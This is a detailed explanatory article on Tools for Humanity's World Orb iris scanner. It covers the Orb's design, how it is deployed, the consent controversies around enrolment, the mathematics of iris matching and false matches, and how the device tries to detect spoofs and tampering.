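# The World Orb: Tools for Humanity's iris-scanning verification device

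## What the Orb is, how it is made and who runs it

The Orb is a ball-shaped camera that photographs a person's face and irises, the coloured rings around the pupils, to certify that they are a real human who has not signed up before. Tools for Humanity designs the Orb for a project called World, which was named Worldcoin until October 2024. Sam Altman of OpenAI and the German entrepreneur Alex Blania co-founded the company in 2019. People who pass the Orb's checks receive a World ID, a credential on their phone that World (2025) describes as an "anonymous proof of human" for use online. In many countries they also receive some of the project's cryptocurrency, Worldcoin (WLD).

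TIME's *The Orb Will See You Now* describes its reporter going through the procedure at the company's San Francisco headquarters in March 2025. The reporter downloaded World App, the project's phone app, showed the Orb a QR code on the phone, and looked into the lens. About a minute later, a World ID and some WLD arrived on the phone. During that minute, sensors checked for a living person, a telephoto lens photographed the irises, and the Orb's processor turned the pictures into an iris code, a string of 12,800 binary digits used to compare one person's iris with another's. The uniqueness check that follows runs on servers, not on the Orb, and looks for a match among the codes of everyone enrolled earlier.

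In the last step, you hold your phone beside the Orb while it transfers your data, and the Orb then deletes its own copy, according to signumgc, who visited a public event in 2026 and described it in *Prevent Double Human*. The company calls this Personal Custody. Nobody asked signumgc for a name or an identity document. Trevor Traina, the company's chief business officer, dislikes the word "scan" and told Birchall (2026), in *How to save the internet*, that the Orb takes a photo "which is then destroyed". That fairly describes the Orb's copy, but the phone keeps one, and numbers derived from the iris code stay on the servers.

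### Four properties

A World ID is useful to a website only if four conditions are met, and each can fail without the others. Uniqueness means the person is new to the system. Genuineness means the person is a living human, not a printed eye, a screen or a mask. Integrity means the device is an authentic Orb that nobody has altered. Verifiability means people outside the company can confirm the other three for themselves instead of taking Tools for Humanity's word for them.

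These properties depend on one another. WorldDAO's *The Orb*, which preserves the hardware chapter of the project's white paper, compares the Orb's task with unlocking a phone. A thief who wants to unlock a stolen phone with a fake eye has to imitate its owner, but a cheat who wants a second World ID only has to look unlike everyone already enrolled. Any convincing fake iris would pass the uniqueness check because it would be new, so even a flawless check is of little use without genuineness. Good cameras don't help either if a laptop can pose as an Orb, because its owner could then submit thousands of invented iris codes without making any fake eyes. To prevent this, each Orb signs its results with a secret key stored in a secure element, a tamper-resistant chip.

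### The case for building a new device

The same engineers concede that phones would have been the fastest route, but they object to them on several grounds. A phone camera resolves too little of the iris. It also works in visible light, in which the surface of the eye produces reflections and brown irises, which most people have, return little light. The Orb uses near-infrared light and a narrow-angle lens. Phones also lack the cameras at several angles and wavelengths that help distinguish an eye from a picture of one, and the engineers point to a widely viewed video in which someone fooled a Samsung phone's iris reader. Finally, a server has to verify that a submission came from a real device and not from software imitating one. iPhones and Google's Pixels contain security chips that could help with this, but most phones in the world do not.

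Commercial iris scanners also fall short on security. Border posts and office buildings use them in controlled places with trusted staff, but an Orb may be in a café, run by someone who is paid for each sign-up and used by people who would earn money by signing up twice. The Orb therefore needs protection against even its own operator, including onboard spoof detection and a way to shut down if anyone opens the case.

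This second argument is stronger because it follows from how the project distributes its devices and doesn't depend on any measurement. The argument from image quality rests on the company's own comparisons, and the chapter is inconsistent about the size of the advantage. The Orb's resolution is "more than an order of magnitude" above iris-recognition standards in one passage and "orders of magnitude" above the industry standard in another. The company has also relaxed its position on phones. World ID now has three levels of verification, according to Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026): a selfie, a government document, or a visit to an Orb. Each business that uses World ID chooses the level it requires.

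### From prototypes to the Orb Mini

According to WorldDAO's copy of the white paper, the first model for large-scale production took three years to develop, including one year of small field trials and another spent moving to manufacturing. The engineers describe the early prototypes as notoriously difficult to use. Each eye had to be inside an invisible box measuring 20 by 10 by 5 millimetres. The team tried mirrors so that people could line themselves up using their reflection, but found that designs that worked in the lab did not work outside it. The successful design uses a wide-angle camera to find the eyes and a movable mirror to aim the telephoto lens at them, so a person only needs to stand within arm's length.

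Use in the field also led to smaller design changes. No battery on the market lasted a full day, so the team designed a swappable one just under the 100 watt-hour limit in transport rules. The chrome coating wore off as operators handled the Orb, so the team covered it with a clear shell two millimetres thick. They added a ring of lights because people in noisy places could not hear the instructions.

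The company lists the 2023 model as Orb 2.0 in its timeline. Its main circuit board tilts by 23.5 degrees, like the Earth's axis, because the designers wanted the sphere to represent the planet.

The project unveiled the next Orb in October 2024, at the event where it also dropped the name Worldcoin. By the company's own figures, the new model has 30% fewer parts and nearly five times the "AI performance" of the previous one (World, 2024). The second figure describes the computing power of a newer Nvidia processor and does not measure how often the Orb identifies a person correctly. Tools for Humanity's timeline calls this model Diamond and shows that the team was already reviewing early versions in Berlin in 2023, the year its predecessor launched. Diamond reached the American market in 2025. Tools for Humanity's published hardware documentation includes an optional wired network connection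 for Orbs that stay in one place, such as those in the company's flagship shops. This is a modest change, but it matters most for distribution, since the older model was designed for an operator on the move with a spare battery.

On 30 April 2025 Tools for Humanity's chief device officer, Rich Heley, presented a handheld version, the Orb Mini. It looks like a smartphone with two large sensors on the front, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI’s ‘World’ Project Launches Tool to Distinguish People from AI Agents*. The Mini does not seem to have shipped. The company's website lists it under "currently developing", and no release announcement has surfaced. The company's head of device product has since left.

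### Manufacturing, and how many Orbs there are

Designing the Orb cost about $50 million of the $244 million that the project had raised by 2025, according to TIME. Production began in Germany, where the company has its second base, in the Bavarian town of Erlangen. Vance (2024), in *Inside the Worldcoin Orb factory*, visited a German factory that was preparing for mass production in the summer of 2024. At the same April 2025 event as the Mini, the company described an American assembly line run with a US manufacturer. CoinDesk (2025) confirms the location as Richardson, a suburb of Dallas, and BeInCrypto reported that the line would supply Orbs for other countries as well as the United States. It is unclear whether the line is running yet. According to the white paper, other companies were expected to build their own Orbs one day, but every model described so far has come from Tools for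 Humanity.

Tools for Humanity planned to place 7,500 Orbs in the United States within about a year, in petrol stations, corner shops and flagship stores across dozens of cities. In February 2026, three months before that deadline, Traina conceded in TIME's *Is Sam Altman’s Orb missing its moment?* that "We've been Orb-constrained." It is not publicly known how many of the 7,500 have arrived. In April the company promised more Orbs for San Francisco, New York and Los Angeles, enough to put most residents within five to ten minutes of one.

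A shortage of devices can't be the whole explanation, though. According to figures TIME collected in South Korea, a couple of dozen Orbs had verified about 55,000 people there since 2023, a little over 2,000 each. The company planned to verify a million people with 250 Orbs over the following twelve months, which comes to 4,000 per Orb, or about eleven a day. An Orb needs about a minute per person, so it could easily verify that many if enough people turned up. At a retail space in central Seoul where the company had installed eight Orbs, the reporter saw few of the passing locals and tourists volunteer.

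### Who runs the Orbs

For most of the project's life, the Orb's operators have not been employees of Tools for Humanity. They are local people or firms who run the devices as contractors and bring the public to them. The company has paid them a commission that depends on how many people they sign up, according to Protos' *World Network wants $100 deposit from users to work its orbs*. It paid in USDC, a cryptocurrency pegged to the dollar, until the autumn of 2023, when it switched to the project's own token, according to Mariblock's *Worldcoin starts paying its orb operators in WLD instead of USDC*. The switch leaves operators exposed to the token's price. An operator may be a marketing firm, as in Kenya, where the government suspended the project within a week of its launch in August 2023. At one Seoul coffee shop, the barista also ran the Orb. Orbs in Singapore are also located in existing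 businesses.

The company has been adding ways to offer Orb scans that depend less on such contractors. Its chief legal officer told Fortune (2025) that for its British launch in June 2025 it planned dedicated premises in shopping centres and on high streets, and later self-service Orbs at large retailers that people would use like cash machines. By that autumn it was looking for big retail partners, and in February 2026 Biometric Update reported a deal with the healthcare company Medirom that could put Orbs into more shops in Japan. The company also piloted a delivery service, "orb-on-demand", in Argentina in 2025 and planned to bring it to San Francisco.

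Private individuals can apply to run an Orb. Under the scheme described on World's *Community Operator* page, an applicant pays a $100 deposit, chooses later whether to buy or rent the device, and earns WLD for each new person it verifies. The page left the final price open and estimated that shipping would start in October 2025. It isn't clear whether any applicants have received their Orbs. If they do, the scheme will be a severe test of the argument for custom hardware, because strangers will keep the device at home and have a financial incentive to verify more people.

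Workplaces are the latest places to get Orbs. The investment firm VanEck was testing one in its office by April 2026, and in October Tools for Humanity began offering them to companies generally. Torpey (2026), in *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes*, quotes the sales deck for a product that marks people on Zoom calls as human: "We'll set up an Orb at your office". The product compares the face picture from the Orb with a live selfie and with frames of the video call, so every employee has to visit an Orb once. Some of the first firms to sign up, including Pantera Capital and Bain Capital (through its crypto arm), had also bought WLD. They have a stake in the project's success, so their interest is weaker evidence of demand.

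### Recruiting and consent

The best-known account of how operators found their first recruits is Guo and Renaldi's 2022 investigation for MIT Technology Review, *Worldcoin’s First Half-Million Test Users Are Treated More Like Unconsenting Subjects*. It followed the field trials through villages in West Java and similar places in two dozen countries, most of them poor. Representatives would appear for a day or two and collect biometric data in exchange for cash, AirPods or the promise of future wealth. In some cases they paid local officials. They gave people little information about the purpose. Fortune (2023) summed up the findings from Indonesia, Ghana and Chile as evidence of deceptive and exploitative practices.

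BuzzFeed News found from internal documents that the company valued the trials mainly as a way to develop the Orb. One confidential presentation described ensuring that a person is "human, unique, and alive" as "an unsolved problem". By then the company had stored almost half a million iris scans. It told BuzzFeed News that it would anonymise and delete the data once it had perfected its systems, but gave no date.

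The company's later replies have been partly contrite. Blania admitted to Vance that the project had not got off to the best start, and Traina told Birchall that it had "initially struggled to explain the technical safeguards". After thieves stole some operators' logins and a black market in World IDs appeared, the company said it had upgraded its security. It has also tightened its handling of personal data and spent much time with regulators. These responses address data and security, but the complaint in 2022 was mostly about how people came to be scanned.

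Later reporting on that point is milder but not reassuring. The Straits Times' *Queues spotted in S'pore as people get their eyes scanned for cryptocurrency* reports that migrant workers made up most of the queue at a Singapore mall, which the newspaper visited on six days in May and June 2024. In the Seoul coffee shop, a 20-year-old student accepted the privacy notice without reading it. "I just came for the money," he told TIME. One student proves little, and plenty of people accept privacy notices unread, but two public bodies have found that the payments undermined consent. In May 2025 Kenya's High Court found that the project had induced people to consent by handing out WLD, and ordered the deletion of the biometric data collected there. In October 2025 the Philippine privacy regulator held that the token payments amounted to "undue influence", which made consent invalid, Torpey reports.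 World said it would appeal against the Philippine order.

The court and the regulator objected to the payment itself, which has been the main reason people come to be scanned. Training or replacing careless operators would therefore solve only part of the problem. Office Orbs may reduce the role of tokens, but an employee whose boss wants a human badge on every call may not feel very free to refuse either.

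### How many people have enrolled

In June 2026, Birchall put the number of people verified at nearly 18 million. This is the company's own figure, and it is distinct from the larger totals in circulation. In April 2025 the project's blockchain account announced 26 million World IDs, but Protos' *Over half of World ID holders haven’t scanned their eyeballs* showed that fewer than half of the holders had ever been to an Orb. The number of verified humans was then 12.35 million. Only about 1.1 million of the people enrolled in spring 2026 were in North America.

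The project's long-term goal is to verify a billion people. In January 2025, Blania told staff to aim for 100 million by the end of that year, according to an internal recording described in Particle.news' *Tools for Humanity CEO Pushes ‘Mission-Only’ Culture as Orb Targets Lag*. The company's public target was 50 million. In January 2026, the total was a little over 17 million. It grew by about 5.5 million between spring 2025 and spring 2026, and at that pace the project would need about 177 more years to reach a billion.

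Gil's *Layoffs Reportedly Hit Sam Altman’s Creepy Eyeball-Scanning Startup* (2026) reported that Tools for Humanity, which had more than 500 employees, told staff in June 2026 that it was cutting jobs. A few months earlier, Traina had said that the company would offer ways to prove that someone is human without the Orb. It has since done so, but EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* reported that in October 2026 the highest of its three verification levels still required a visit to an Orb.

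## How the Orb photographs an iris and tells people apart

Photographing an iris in detail from arm's length requires a long lens, which has a narrow field of view. The Orb's telephoto camera covers about 5 degrees, roughly the width of three fingers held out in front of you. Most of the capture procedure serves to get one eye within that view, in focus and well lit.

According to WorldDAO, the 2023 model uses a neural network to find both eyes in the wide-angle camera's picture, then turns its mirror towards one of them. On the current model, the mirror is the golden "window" on the front, and two small motors keep adjusting it as the person moves.

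The telephoto camera focuses with a liquid lens, which changes shape under a voltage and can refocus within milliseconds. A neural network checks and corrects the focus, and the electronics can position the plane of sharpest focus to within 0.4 millimetres. The Orb then fires a pulse of infrared light exactly when the camera takes the picture. The short exposure prevents small movements from blurring the image, and the pulse is bright enough to overpower most of the sunlight. The sensor exposes all its pixels at once, so a moving eye doesn't look warped.

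A small microcontroller times the lamps, lens and mirror. An Nvidia Jetson, a compact computer built for neural networks, analyses the pictures and checks, for example, that the eye is open. The lamps' pulses need more current than the battery can deliver at once, so today's Orb stores energy in supercapacitors. The company says independent standards for eye safety cover the lamps. *Diamond Front Unit v6.4* (2025), the design of the current lighting board, includes a circuit that detects whether any lamp is on.

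The two models work in much the same way. The table compares the 2023 hardware, called Pearl in the *orb firmware* files, with the Diamond design that Tools for Humanity published in September 2025.

| | 2023 model (Pearl) | Current model (Diamond) |
|---|---|---|
| Main computer | Nvidia Jetson Xavier NX | Nvidia Jetson Orin NX |
| Infrared light | 740, 850 and 940 nm | 850 and 940 nm |
| Storage | Internal 250 GB SSD | Removable SD card |
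| Polarising filter | None documented | Motorised, with two orientations |

The polarising filter lets the Orb photograph the eye in two orientations of light, which reduces reflections and shows more of the iris. Both models also have thermal and depth sensors for detecting fakes, but the iris code doesn't depend on them.

### Why the Orb uses infrared

Irises differ in their texture of fibres, ridges and pits. In brown eyes the pigment melanin hides much of this texture in ordinary light, but melanin is nearly transparent in the near infrared. At the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Quinn, Grother and Matey tested matching programs from 13 institutions on about a quarter of a million iris images from just over 200 people (*IREX IX Part Two Multispectral Iris Recognition*, 2019). Pale eyes were easier to match than dark ones in visible light, but dark eyes tended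 to do better in the near infrared. The researchers couldn't tell whether dark irises are inherently easier to match in the near infrared or developers had tuned their programs on brown eyes.

The best single wavelength was probably around 850 nanometres, which both Orbs use. Accuracy improved significantly when the researchers combined results at 910 nanometres with results at 700 or 800. This suggests that the 740-nanometre lamps might have usefully complemented the 940-nanometre ones. Tools for Humanity's overview of the new hardware doesn't explain why the company removed the 740-nanometre lamps, and there seems to be no published comparison of the two models' accuracy.

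### How sharp the pictures are

The eye camera in the current Orb has 1.8 megapixels, far fewer than a cheap phone camera. That isn't a problem in itself, because only the pixels across the iris count. The Orb concentrates its pixels on a patch a few centimetres wide, rather than spreading them over a whole face or room as a phone does.

The white paper gives no figure in pixels per millimetre for its two claims about resolution, but a rough estimate is possible. At a distance of 40 centimetres, a 5-degree view is about 35 millimetres wide. Test images from the Orb are 1,440 pixels wide, or about 41 pixels per millimetre. The international standard for iris images recommends at least 10, so the Orb has about four times the recommended minimum along a line, or 17 times by area.

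The white paper's more modest phrase, "more than an order of magnitude", is defensible if it refers to area. "Orders of magnitude" is not defensible even by area, because it implies at least 100 times the minimum resolution. The test images are 1,080 pixels high, so even if a 12-millimetre iris filled the picture from top to bottom, the Orb would have only nine times the minimum along a line and about 80 times by area.

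When Quinn and colleagues shrank their images, the programs started to confuse different people's irises at about 13 pixels per millimetre, which is above the standard's recommended minimum. They concluded that finer sampling could improve accuracy. Their result doesn't show how much accuracy a camera would gain by going from, say, 20 pixels per millimetre to 40.

### From picture to iris code

The Orb computes an iris code using a version of a method that the computer scientist John Daugman published in 1993. WorldDAO's *Biometrics* explains this version.

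The software first finds the iris in the picture, a step called segmentation. A neural network labels every pixel as pupil, iris, white of the eye, eyelash and so on. One part of the network identifies the shape of the eye and another identifies whatever covers it. This division saved the engineers a lot of work, because marking the shape of an eye in a training picture takes about four minutes and tracing its eyelashes takes 20 to 80. The software rejects pictures that are blurred or show too little of the iris.

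It then unrolls the ring-shaped iris into a rectangle, as if you cut a rubber ring and stretched it flat. One side of the rectangle runs around the pupil and the other runs from the pupil to the white of the eye. The rectangle is always the same size, so the width of the pupil and the person's distance from the Orb make little difference. The line between the two pupils shows how far the head was tilted.

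Next, the software applies Gabor filters, which are small wave patterns that fade out away from the centre. At each point on a grid, it calculates how well the iris texture lines up with the wave. The result has two parts, one sensitive to lines and the other to edges. The software records only whether each part is positive or negative, which gives two bits per point for each filter. Ignoring the strength of the response makes the code more robust to changes in lighting, because a brighter lamp changes the strength much more than the sign. Responses close to zero can still change sign between photos.

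The uniqueness check compares codes by their Hamming distance, the share of bits that differ, leaving out bits that eyelids or lashes obscured. Codes from two different eyes differ in about half their bits, like two series of coin tosses. To allow for tilted heads, the software tries several rotations and keeps the closest fit, which lowers the average distance between different eyes to about 0.45. Two pictures of the same eye usually have a distance below 0.3. In the company's own tests, the typical distance was 0.08 within one session and 0.2 between sessions, which were often weeks apart.

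### Two kinds of error

The system treats two iris codes as the same person's if the distance between them is below a threshold, which the white paper places somewhere between 0.3 and 0.38. If codes from two different people fall below the threshold, the result is a false match, and the Orb wrongly turns away a newcomer. A false non-match occurs when two pictures of one person produce codes that are too far apart, and that person can get a second World ID. Lowering the threshold reduces false matches but increases false non-matches.

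Only false matches become more of a problem as the project grows, because a newcomer's code has to differ from that of everyone enrolled so far, while someone trying to enroll a second time has to differ only from their own earlier code. If *p* is the chance of a false match between two people and *n* people have enrolled, the chance that the system wrongly refuses the next newcomer is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. While this is small, it is about *np*, and the total number of people wrongly refused so far is about *n*²*p*/2.

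If each eye gave one false match per million comparisons (a figure chosen for illustration), a system that used one eye would refuse 63% of genuine newcomers once a million people had enrolled. If the system refused people only when both eyes matched, and the two eyes were independent, the chance of a false match between two people would drop to one in a trillion. The billionth newcomer would then have about a 0.1% chance of being wrongly refused, and about 500,000 people would be wrongly refused while the first billion enrolled. At the project's present size of nearly 18 million people, the total would be about 160.

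WorldDAO's copy of the white paper concludes that a system for billions of people has to refuse someone only when both eyes match an earlier enrolment. Refusing anyone who matches on either eye would break down after a few million enrolments.

Requiring both eyes to match before flagging someone as a returning user makes cheating easier. If each eye has a false non-match rate of 0.5%, the project's cautious early estimate, a returning person escapes detection about one time in 100. If one matching eye were enough, the figure would be one in 40,000. A cheat also needs to disguise only one eye, and can try more than once.

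All these calculations assume that the two eyes are independent, which is not entirely true. *IREX 10*, NIST's continuing test of iris-recognition software, points out that a blink or sudden movement tends to spoil both pictures. When one eye isn't recognised, the other often isn't either, so using a second eye improves accuracy only moderately. These joint failures also make the 1% figure above an overestimate.

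Correlated false matches would be more serious. An early NIST study of twins photographed in 2010 found no evidence that identical twins' irises resemble each other more than strangers' do. Daugman later found a small but real correlation between twins' irises, and between a person's left and right irises. According to NIST, he added in 2023 that the correlation is much stronger in at least some newer programs based on deep learning, the approach Tools for Humanity was researching when it wrote the white paper. If a false match on one eye raised the chance of a false match on the other from one in a million to one in 10,000, the number of people refused among the first billion would rise from 500,000 to about 48 million.

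Better software can't immediately fix the codes already in the database. The company can't compare a new kind of code with the old kind, so the Orb has to compute both for each newcomer and the server has to check both sets. The risk from the old codes stops growing but doesn't go away. To replace the old codes, the company needs the original pictures, so people have to supply the copies on their phones or visit an Orb again.

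### The evidence on accuracy

The classic evidence that irises can distinguish very large numbers of people is Daugman's *Results from 200 billion iris cross-comparisons* (2005). The United Arab Emirates gave him the codes of 632,500 irises from its border checks, covering 152 nationalities, and he compared every iris with every other. At a threshold of 0.262, he found one false match in 200 billion comparisons. Raising the threshold slightly, to 0.317, made false matches 200,000 times more frequent, at one in a million. Daugman was testing his own algorithm, but a separate test sponsored by the US government, with 1.7 billion comparisons, gave consistent results.

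The 200 billion comparisons were all between different eyes, so they don't measure false non-matches. For those, Daugman showed results from two cameras. Two pictures of the same eye differed in 2% of their bits on average with the better camera and 11% with the worse one, while the difference between strangers' eyes hardly changed. This is good support for Tools for Humanity's decision to invest in optics, since a better camera mainly helps the system recognise people it has seen before.

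The company's own evidence is much weaker. The white paper gives the Orb a false match rate of one in 40 trillion. That figure seems to be calculated, because it is almost exactly the square of the 1.6 in 10 million chance, given in the same chapter, that two different eyes have a distance below 0.38. If so, it assumes that false matches in a person's two eyes are independent. If the rate is right, only about 12,500 of the first billion people would be wrongly refused.

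The test described alongside it could not have confirmed such a rate. Tools for Humanity compared 2.5 million pairs of iris images from 303 people and classified every pair correctly. Even if the pairs were independent, that result would only show that the error rate is probably below about one in a million. They were not independent, because 303 people can form only 45,753 different pairs, and the rest of the comparisons reuse the same eyes. The participants were project contributors and paid volunteers, not members of the public signing up.

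The project has also published a version of its recognition software, which Worldcoin Foundation's *Iris Recognition Inference System* describes as "capable of verifying uniqueness among billions of users". The accompanying *IRIS Performance Card* covers three sets of images:

- **ICE 2005**, a public set of 2,953 images from 132 people. With the threshold set to allow one false match in 10,000 comparisons, the software missed 0.6% of true matches. The best of four other open-source programs missed 3.4%.
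- **ND-LG4000**, a public set from the University of Notre Dame. The test used 2,187 images from 68 people and about 2.4 million comparisons, but the developers had trained part of the software on other people from the same collection.
- **An in-house set** of just over 2,000 Orb images from 98 people, taken indoors and outdoors. An adapted version of the software missed fewer than one true match in 10,000, at a false match rate of one in a million.

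The in-house result is the best of the three and the hardest to check, because it comes from the company's own images. The project attributes this result largely to the Orb's autofocus and strict control of image quality.

*Lowering the Barrier to IREX Participation* (Khan, Flynn and Czajka, 2026), an independent study, shows how much that quality control matters. The researchers ran World's open software on eight collections of images from other cameras. In a collection of 1,000 people, many of them wearing glasses, the software missed 0.8% of true matches among the images it accepted, at a false match rate of one in 1,000. The researchers' own program, ArcIris, missed 3.4%. But World's software failed to process 12% of that collection, 63% of one in which people wore clear contact lenses or none, and 67% of one with deliberately varied image quality. Counting these failures as misses raised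 its miss rate in the first collection to 11.8%, compared with 3.9% for ArcIris.

Khan and colleagues were presenting a competing program, and these failure rates probably don't carry over to the Orb, which takes sharper pictures and can take another if the first is poor. The test does show that part of the software's accuracy comes from rejecting some images. Because the test used other cameras, it can't show whether some people's eyes fail repeatedly with the Orb, which is what matters in practice.

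The best benchmark for the field as a whole is IREX 10, in which developers send their software to NIST, which runs it on images the developers have never seen. In the main test, the software searches for people among 500,000 others using images of both eyes. Neurotechnology's *IREX 10 Evaluation* (2026) reports that the company led all 35 participants in May, ranking the right person first in 99.83% of searches. NIST considers that kind of score relevant when a human reviews the results. A uniqueness check is closer to NIST's other measure, which fixes the false-alarm rate and counts the misses.

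One strong program, whose results NIST updated in May 2026, missed 0.51% of enrolled people when set so that 1% of searches for someone not in the database produced a false match. With false matches cut to 0.1% of those searches, it missed 0.61%. ArcIris, which ranked 27th, missed 4.8% at the 1% setting. Even the 0.1% setting is loose by World's standards, at one false match per 500 million pairs of people. The illustrative system above needed a rate 2,000 times lower to serve a billion people.

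World's published software had not gone through this test by May 2026, since Khan and colleagues state that they were the first to submit an open-source program to IREX. Tools for Humanity could have entered a private version, but no announcement of one has surfaced. An entry would be useful even though NIST would test the software on its own images, typically 640 by 480 pixels, rather than on images from the Orb's camera.

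NIST also checks whether accuracy varies between groups. For the program with the 0.51% miss rate, race, sex and eye colour were poor predictors of a miss across more than 311,000 searches. But the analysis covered only black and white people, and more than two-thirds of the test data came from white men. Daugman and colleagues have suggested that very dark irises, such as those of many West Africans, may be slightly harder to tell apart because they often have coarser features.

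World doesn't appear to have published such a breakdown for the Orb. The white paper says that its 303 participants varied in age, skin tone and eye colour, and that some had eye diseases, but it gives no separate results for these groups. With so few participants, separate rates would not have been very reliable.

No error rates from real enrolments seem to be public. They would be hard to work out from ordinary records, which wouldn't show whether a person who was refused had really enrolled before, or whether a person who was accepted was really new. The company could still measure false non-matches by asking enrolled volunteers to return to an Orb in an ordinary shop and counting how many it fails to recognise.

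## How the Orb tries to detect fakes and tampering

Someone could try to get a second World ID without beating the matching software by showing the cameras a fake eye (a spoof), altering an Orb, or building a device that passes for one. They could also exploit people, by paying a stranger to be scanned and hand over the World ID or by stealing an operator's login. The Orb's sensors are meant to catch spoofs, and its security chips protect the device. Neither does much to prevent the exploitation of people, which accounts for most of the failures that have come to light so far.

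### What a fake is worth

Tools for Humanity argues that the Orb needs elaborate spoof detection because a cheater only has to look different from everyone already enrolled, and each success earns money.

A thief can use one good fake repeatedly on a stolen phone, but a fake eye works only once at the Orb, because its iris code then joins the database and the uniqueness check should catch it next time. Getting a thousand World IDs with fakes would take a thousand different irises and a thousand sessions of about a minute each. The difficulty of a large-scale attack therefore depends largely on how much effort each extra fake takes. WorldDAO's *World ID*, another chapter of the white paper, also says that the effort behind a successful attack is what matters, but doesn't estimate it.

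In May 2025 a new member was getting about 40 or 50 WLD, in instalments, according to Adrian Ludwig, the company's chief architect and head of security, who took questions from a web-standards group in W3C CCG's *[MINUTES] CCG Weekly 2025-05-06* (2025). Biometric Update's *Worldcoin may have a biometric data black market problem* relays a report by the Chinese outlet BlockBeats that fraudsters were offering iris scans for less than $30 in 2023. BlockBeats didn't establish whether the scans were genuine or had ever worked, so the price is uncertain. If it is roughly right, a fake eye has to cost less than about $30, including the time spent getting it past the Orb, or the cheat would do better to pay a real person. That limit would rise if more services required a World ID, since buyers would then be paying for access as well as tokens.

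### What the sensors look for

WorldDAO reports that the engineers started by asking which measurable features humans have, then tried many sensors before settling on a set. According to Tools for Humanity's documentation, two cameras in the current Orb are mainly for anti-spoofing. The thermal camera picks up the heat that a face gives off. A printed photo is at room temperature, and a screen doesn't warm up in the pattern of a face. The depth camera sends out infrared light and times its return to map distances, so a photo of a face shows up as flat.

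A good mask isn't flat, and the person wearing it will warm it. Using different infrared wavelengths may help detect one, since materials that look alike to the eye can reflect very different amounts of infrared. The 2023 model used its three wavelengths partly to detect spoofs, and it is unclear whether dropping one made fakes harder to spot. Ludwig also mentioned checks on the shape of the face and on tiny movements that suggest blood flow, and said the Orb runs "dozens" of separate models to detect fraud.

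The hardest case may be a real person wearing a contact lens with a printed pattern, because the face is warm, solid and alive and only the iris is fake. Ludwig told the W3C CCG that the Orb can detect a lens because polarised light reacts to thin films in a recognisable way, and that it can then judge whether the lens changes the picture of the iris. Ordinary contact lenses pass, but the Orb tends to refuse coloured ones, even when the wearer isn't trying to cheat.

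All these checks run on the Orb itself, so the pictures don't have to go to a server. This protects privacy and leaves an attacker no stream of images to intercept. However, when a new type of fake appears, the company can send better software to the Orbs but can't simply run it on earlier enrollees' pictures, because it has arranged for those to exist only on people's phones. WorldDAO's *Worldcoin Protocol* describes the Orb as "the only trusted component in the system" during verification. If the Orb wrongly accepts a fake as human, nothing later in the process is likely to correct it.

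### The Samsung comparison

The research firm Forrester doubts that iris scanners can keep fakes out. Its *Worldcoin Orb Identity Verification Device Faces Headwinds In Mass Adoption*, published soon after the Orb's American launch, points to the iris scanner that Samsung introduced with its Galaxy Note 7 in 2016. Within a year, hackers had fooled it with a photo of the owner's eyes and a contact lens. The white paper cites a demonstration on a later phone, the Galaxy S8. Forrester predicts that the phone-sized Orb "will likely be susceptible to these same issues".

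The company's reply, which Forrester prints alongside, is that thermal sensors and other checks make an attack on the Orb costly and complex.

This is a good reply for the ball-shaped Orb. The hack proves that an iris pattern is easy to copy and that a scanner that checks little else may not detect the copy. It proves very little about a device that also measures heat and depth. The comparison does understate the Orb's risk in one respect, because its attackers don't need a picture of anyone in particular. But Forrester's prediction was about the Orb Mini, and it is more plausible for that device. A handheld device may not have room for every sensor in the ball-shaped Orb, and nobody outside the company can check because the Mini hasn't shipped.

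The reply also doesn't show how often either device detects fakes, because a list of sensors shows only what an Orb could detect. The detection rate also depends on software, most of which the company keeps private, and the only way to measure it is to test the Orb with many fakes.

### Testing with fakes

Laboratories test how well biometric devices detect fakes by following an international standard, ISO/IEC 30107-3, *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023). They measure two errors, which the testing laboratory iBeta describes on its website: accepting a fake and rejecting a real person. A lab has to report both, because a device that rejected everyone would never accept a fake. A device could pass while rejecting up to 15% of real people, according to Biometric Update's *iBeta biometrics lab busy with 5 PAD tests* (PAD stands for presentation attack detection).

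Passing a lab test is also limited evidence that a device is secure. If a device rejects all 300 fakes of one type, the lab can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 1% of such fakes would get through. At a 1% rate, a persistent cheat would succeed once in every 100 tries on average, which would take less than two hours at the Orb's pace if nobody noticed. The result also doesn't cover types of fake that the lab didn't think of, which an inventive cheat would use.

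Even so, a published pass would be much better than the present evidence. No accredited or independent spoof test of the Orb has turned up, though such tests exist for irises. In 2020 an IrisGuard system that included an Android phone passed iBeta's Level 1, the easiest of its three levels, according to Biometric Update's *IrisGuard iris biometrics declared compliant with ISO/IEC spoof attack detection standard*. The result is awkward for Forrester because it suggests that even a phone-sized iris scanner can resist simple fakes. It is also awkward for Tools for Humanity, whose far more elaborate device has no comparable result.

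The toughest test, iBeta's Level 3, may not be open to the Orb yet. It covered only faces when it launched in June 2025, according to Biometric Update's *iBeta’s biometric presentation attack detection testing levels up*. Yoti became the first company to pass it in January 2026.

Tools for Humanity has described its own testing. At the W3C CCG meeting, someone asked Ludwig about false eyes, textured lenses, replayed videos and synthetic images. He answered that an internal team attacks the Orb using sets of known biometric attacks, such as those NIST produces, and that the company could share the test suites, but he gave no results. *Worldcoin* (2023), a review by the security firm Trail of Bits, lists 12 software issues, none of which concern fakes.

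Ludwig added that the company was still debating whether to publish its fraud-detection models. Keeping them secret is defensible, since a cheat could practise against a public copy. The same reasoning doesn't justify keeping error rates secret. Figures such as how often an Orb accepts a silicone mask would be of little use to a cheat but would help a business decide whether to rely on World ID.

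### Protecting the device itself

The secure element in each Orb generates its own private key and never releases it, so someone who copied all of an Orb's software still couldn't sign results as that Orb. The project keeps a registry of the matching public keys, and only Orbs with a registered key can issue World IDs. According to WorldDAO's *Hardware*, the company also burns another set of secrets into the Nvidia processor during manufacture, using microscopic fuses that nobody can reset. The servers can use keys derived from these secrets to check that they are communicating with the same device.

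A separate security microcontroller monitors the Orb for tampering. If it detects someone getting into the case, or abnormal conditions around the device, it erases the keys, and the Orb can no longer enrol anyone. The microcontroller has a backup battery that charges from the main one even while the Orb is switched off, so removing the main battery doesn't disable tamper detection.

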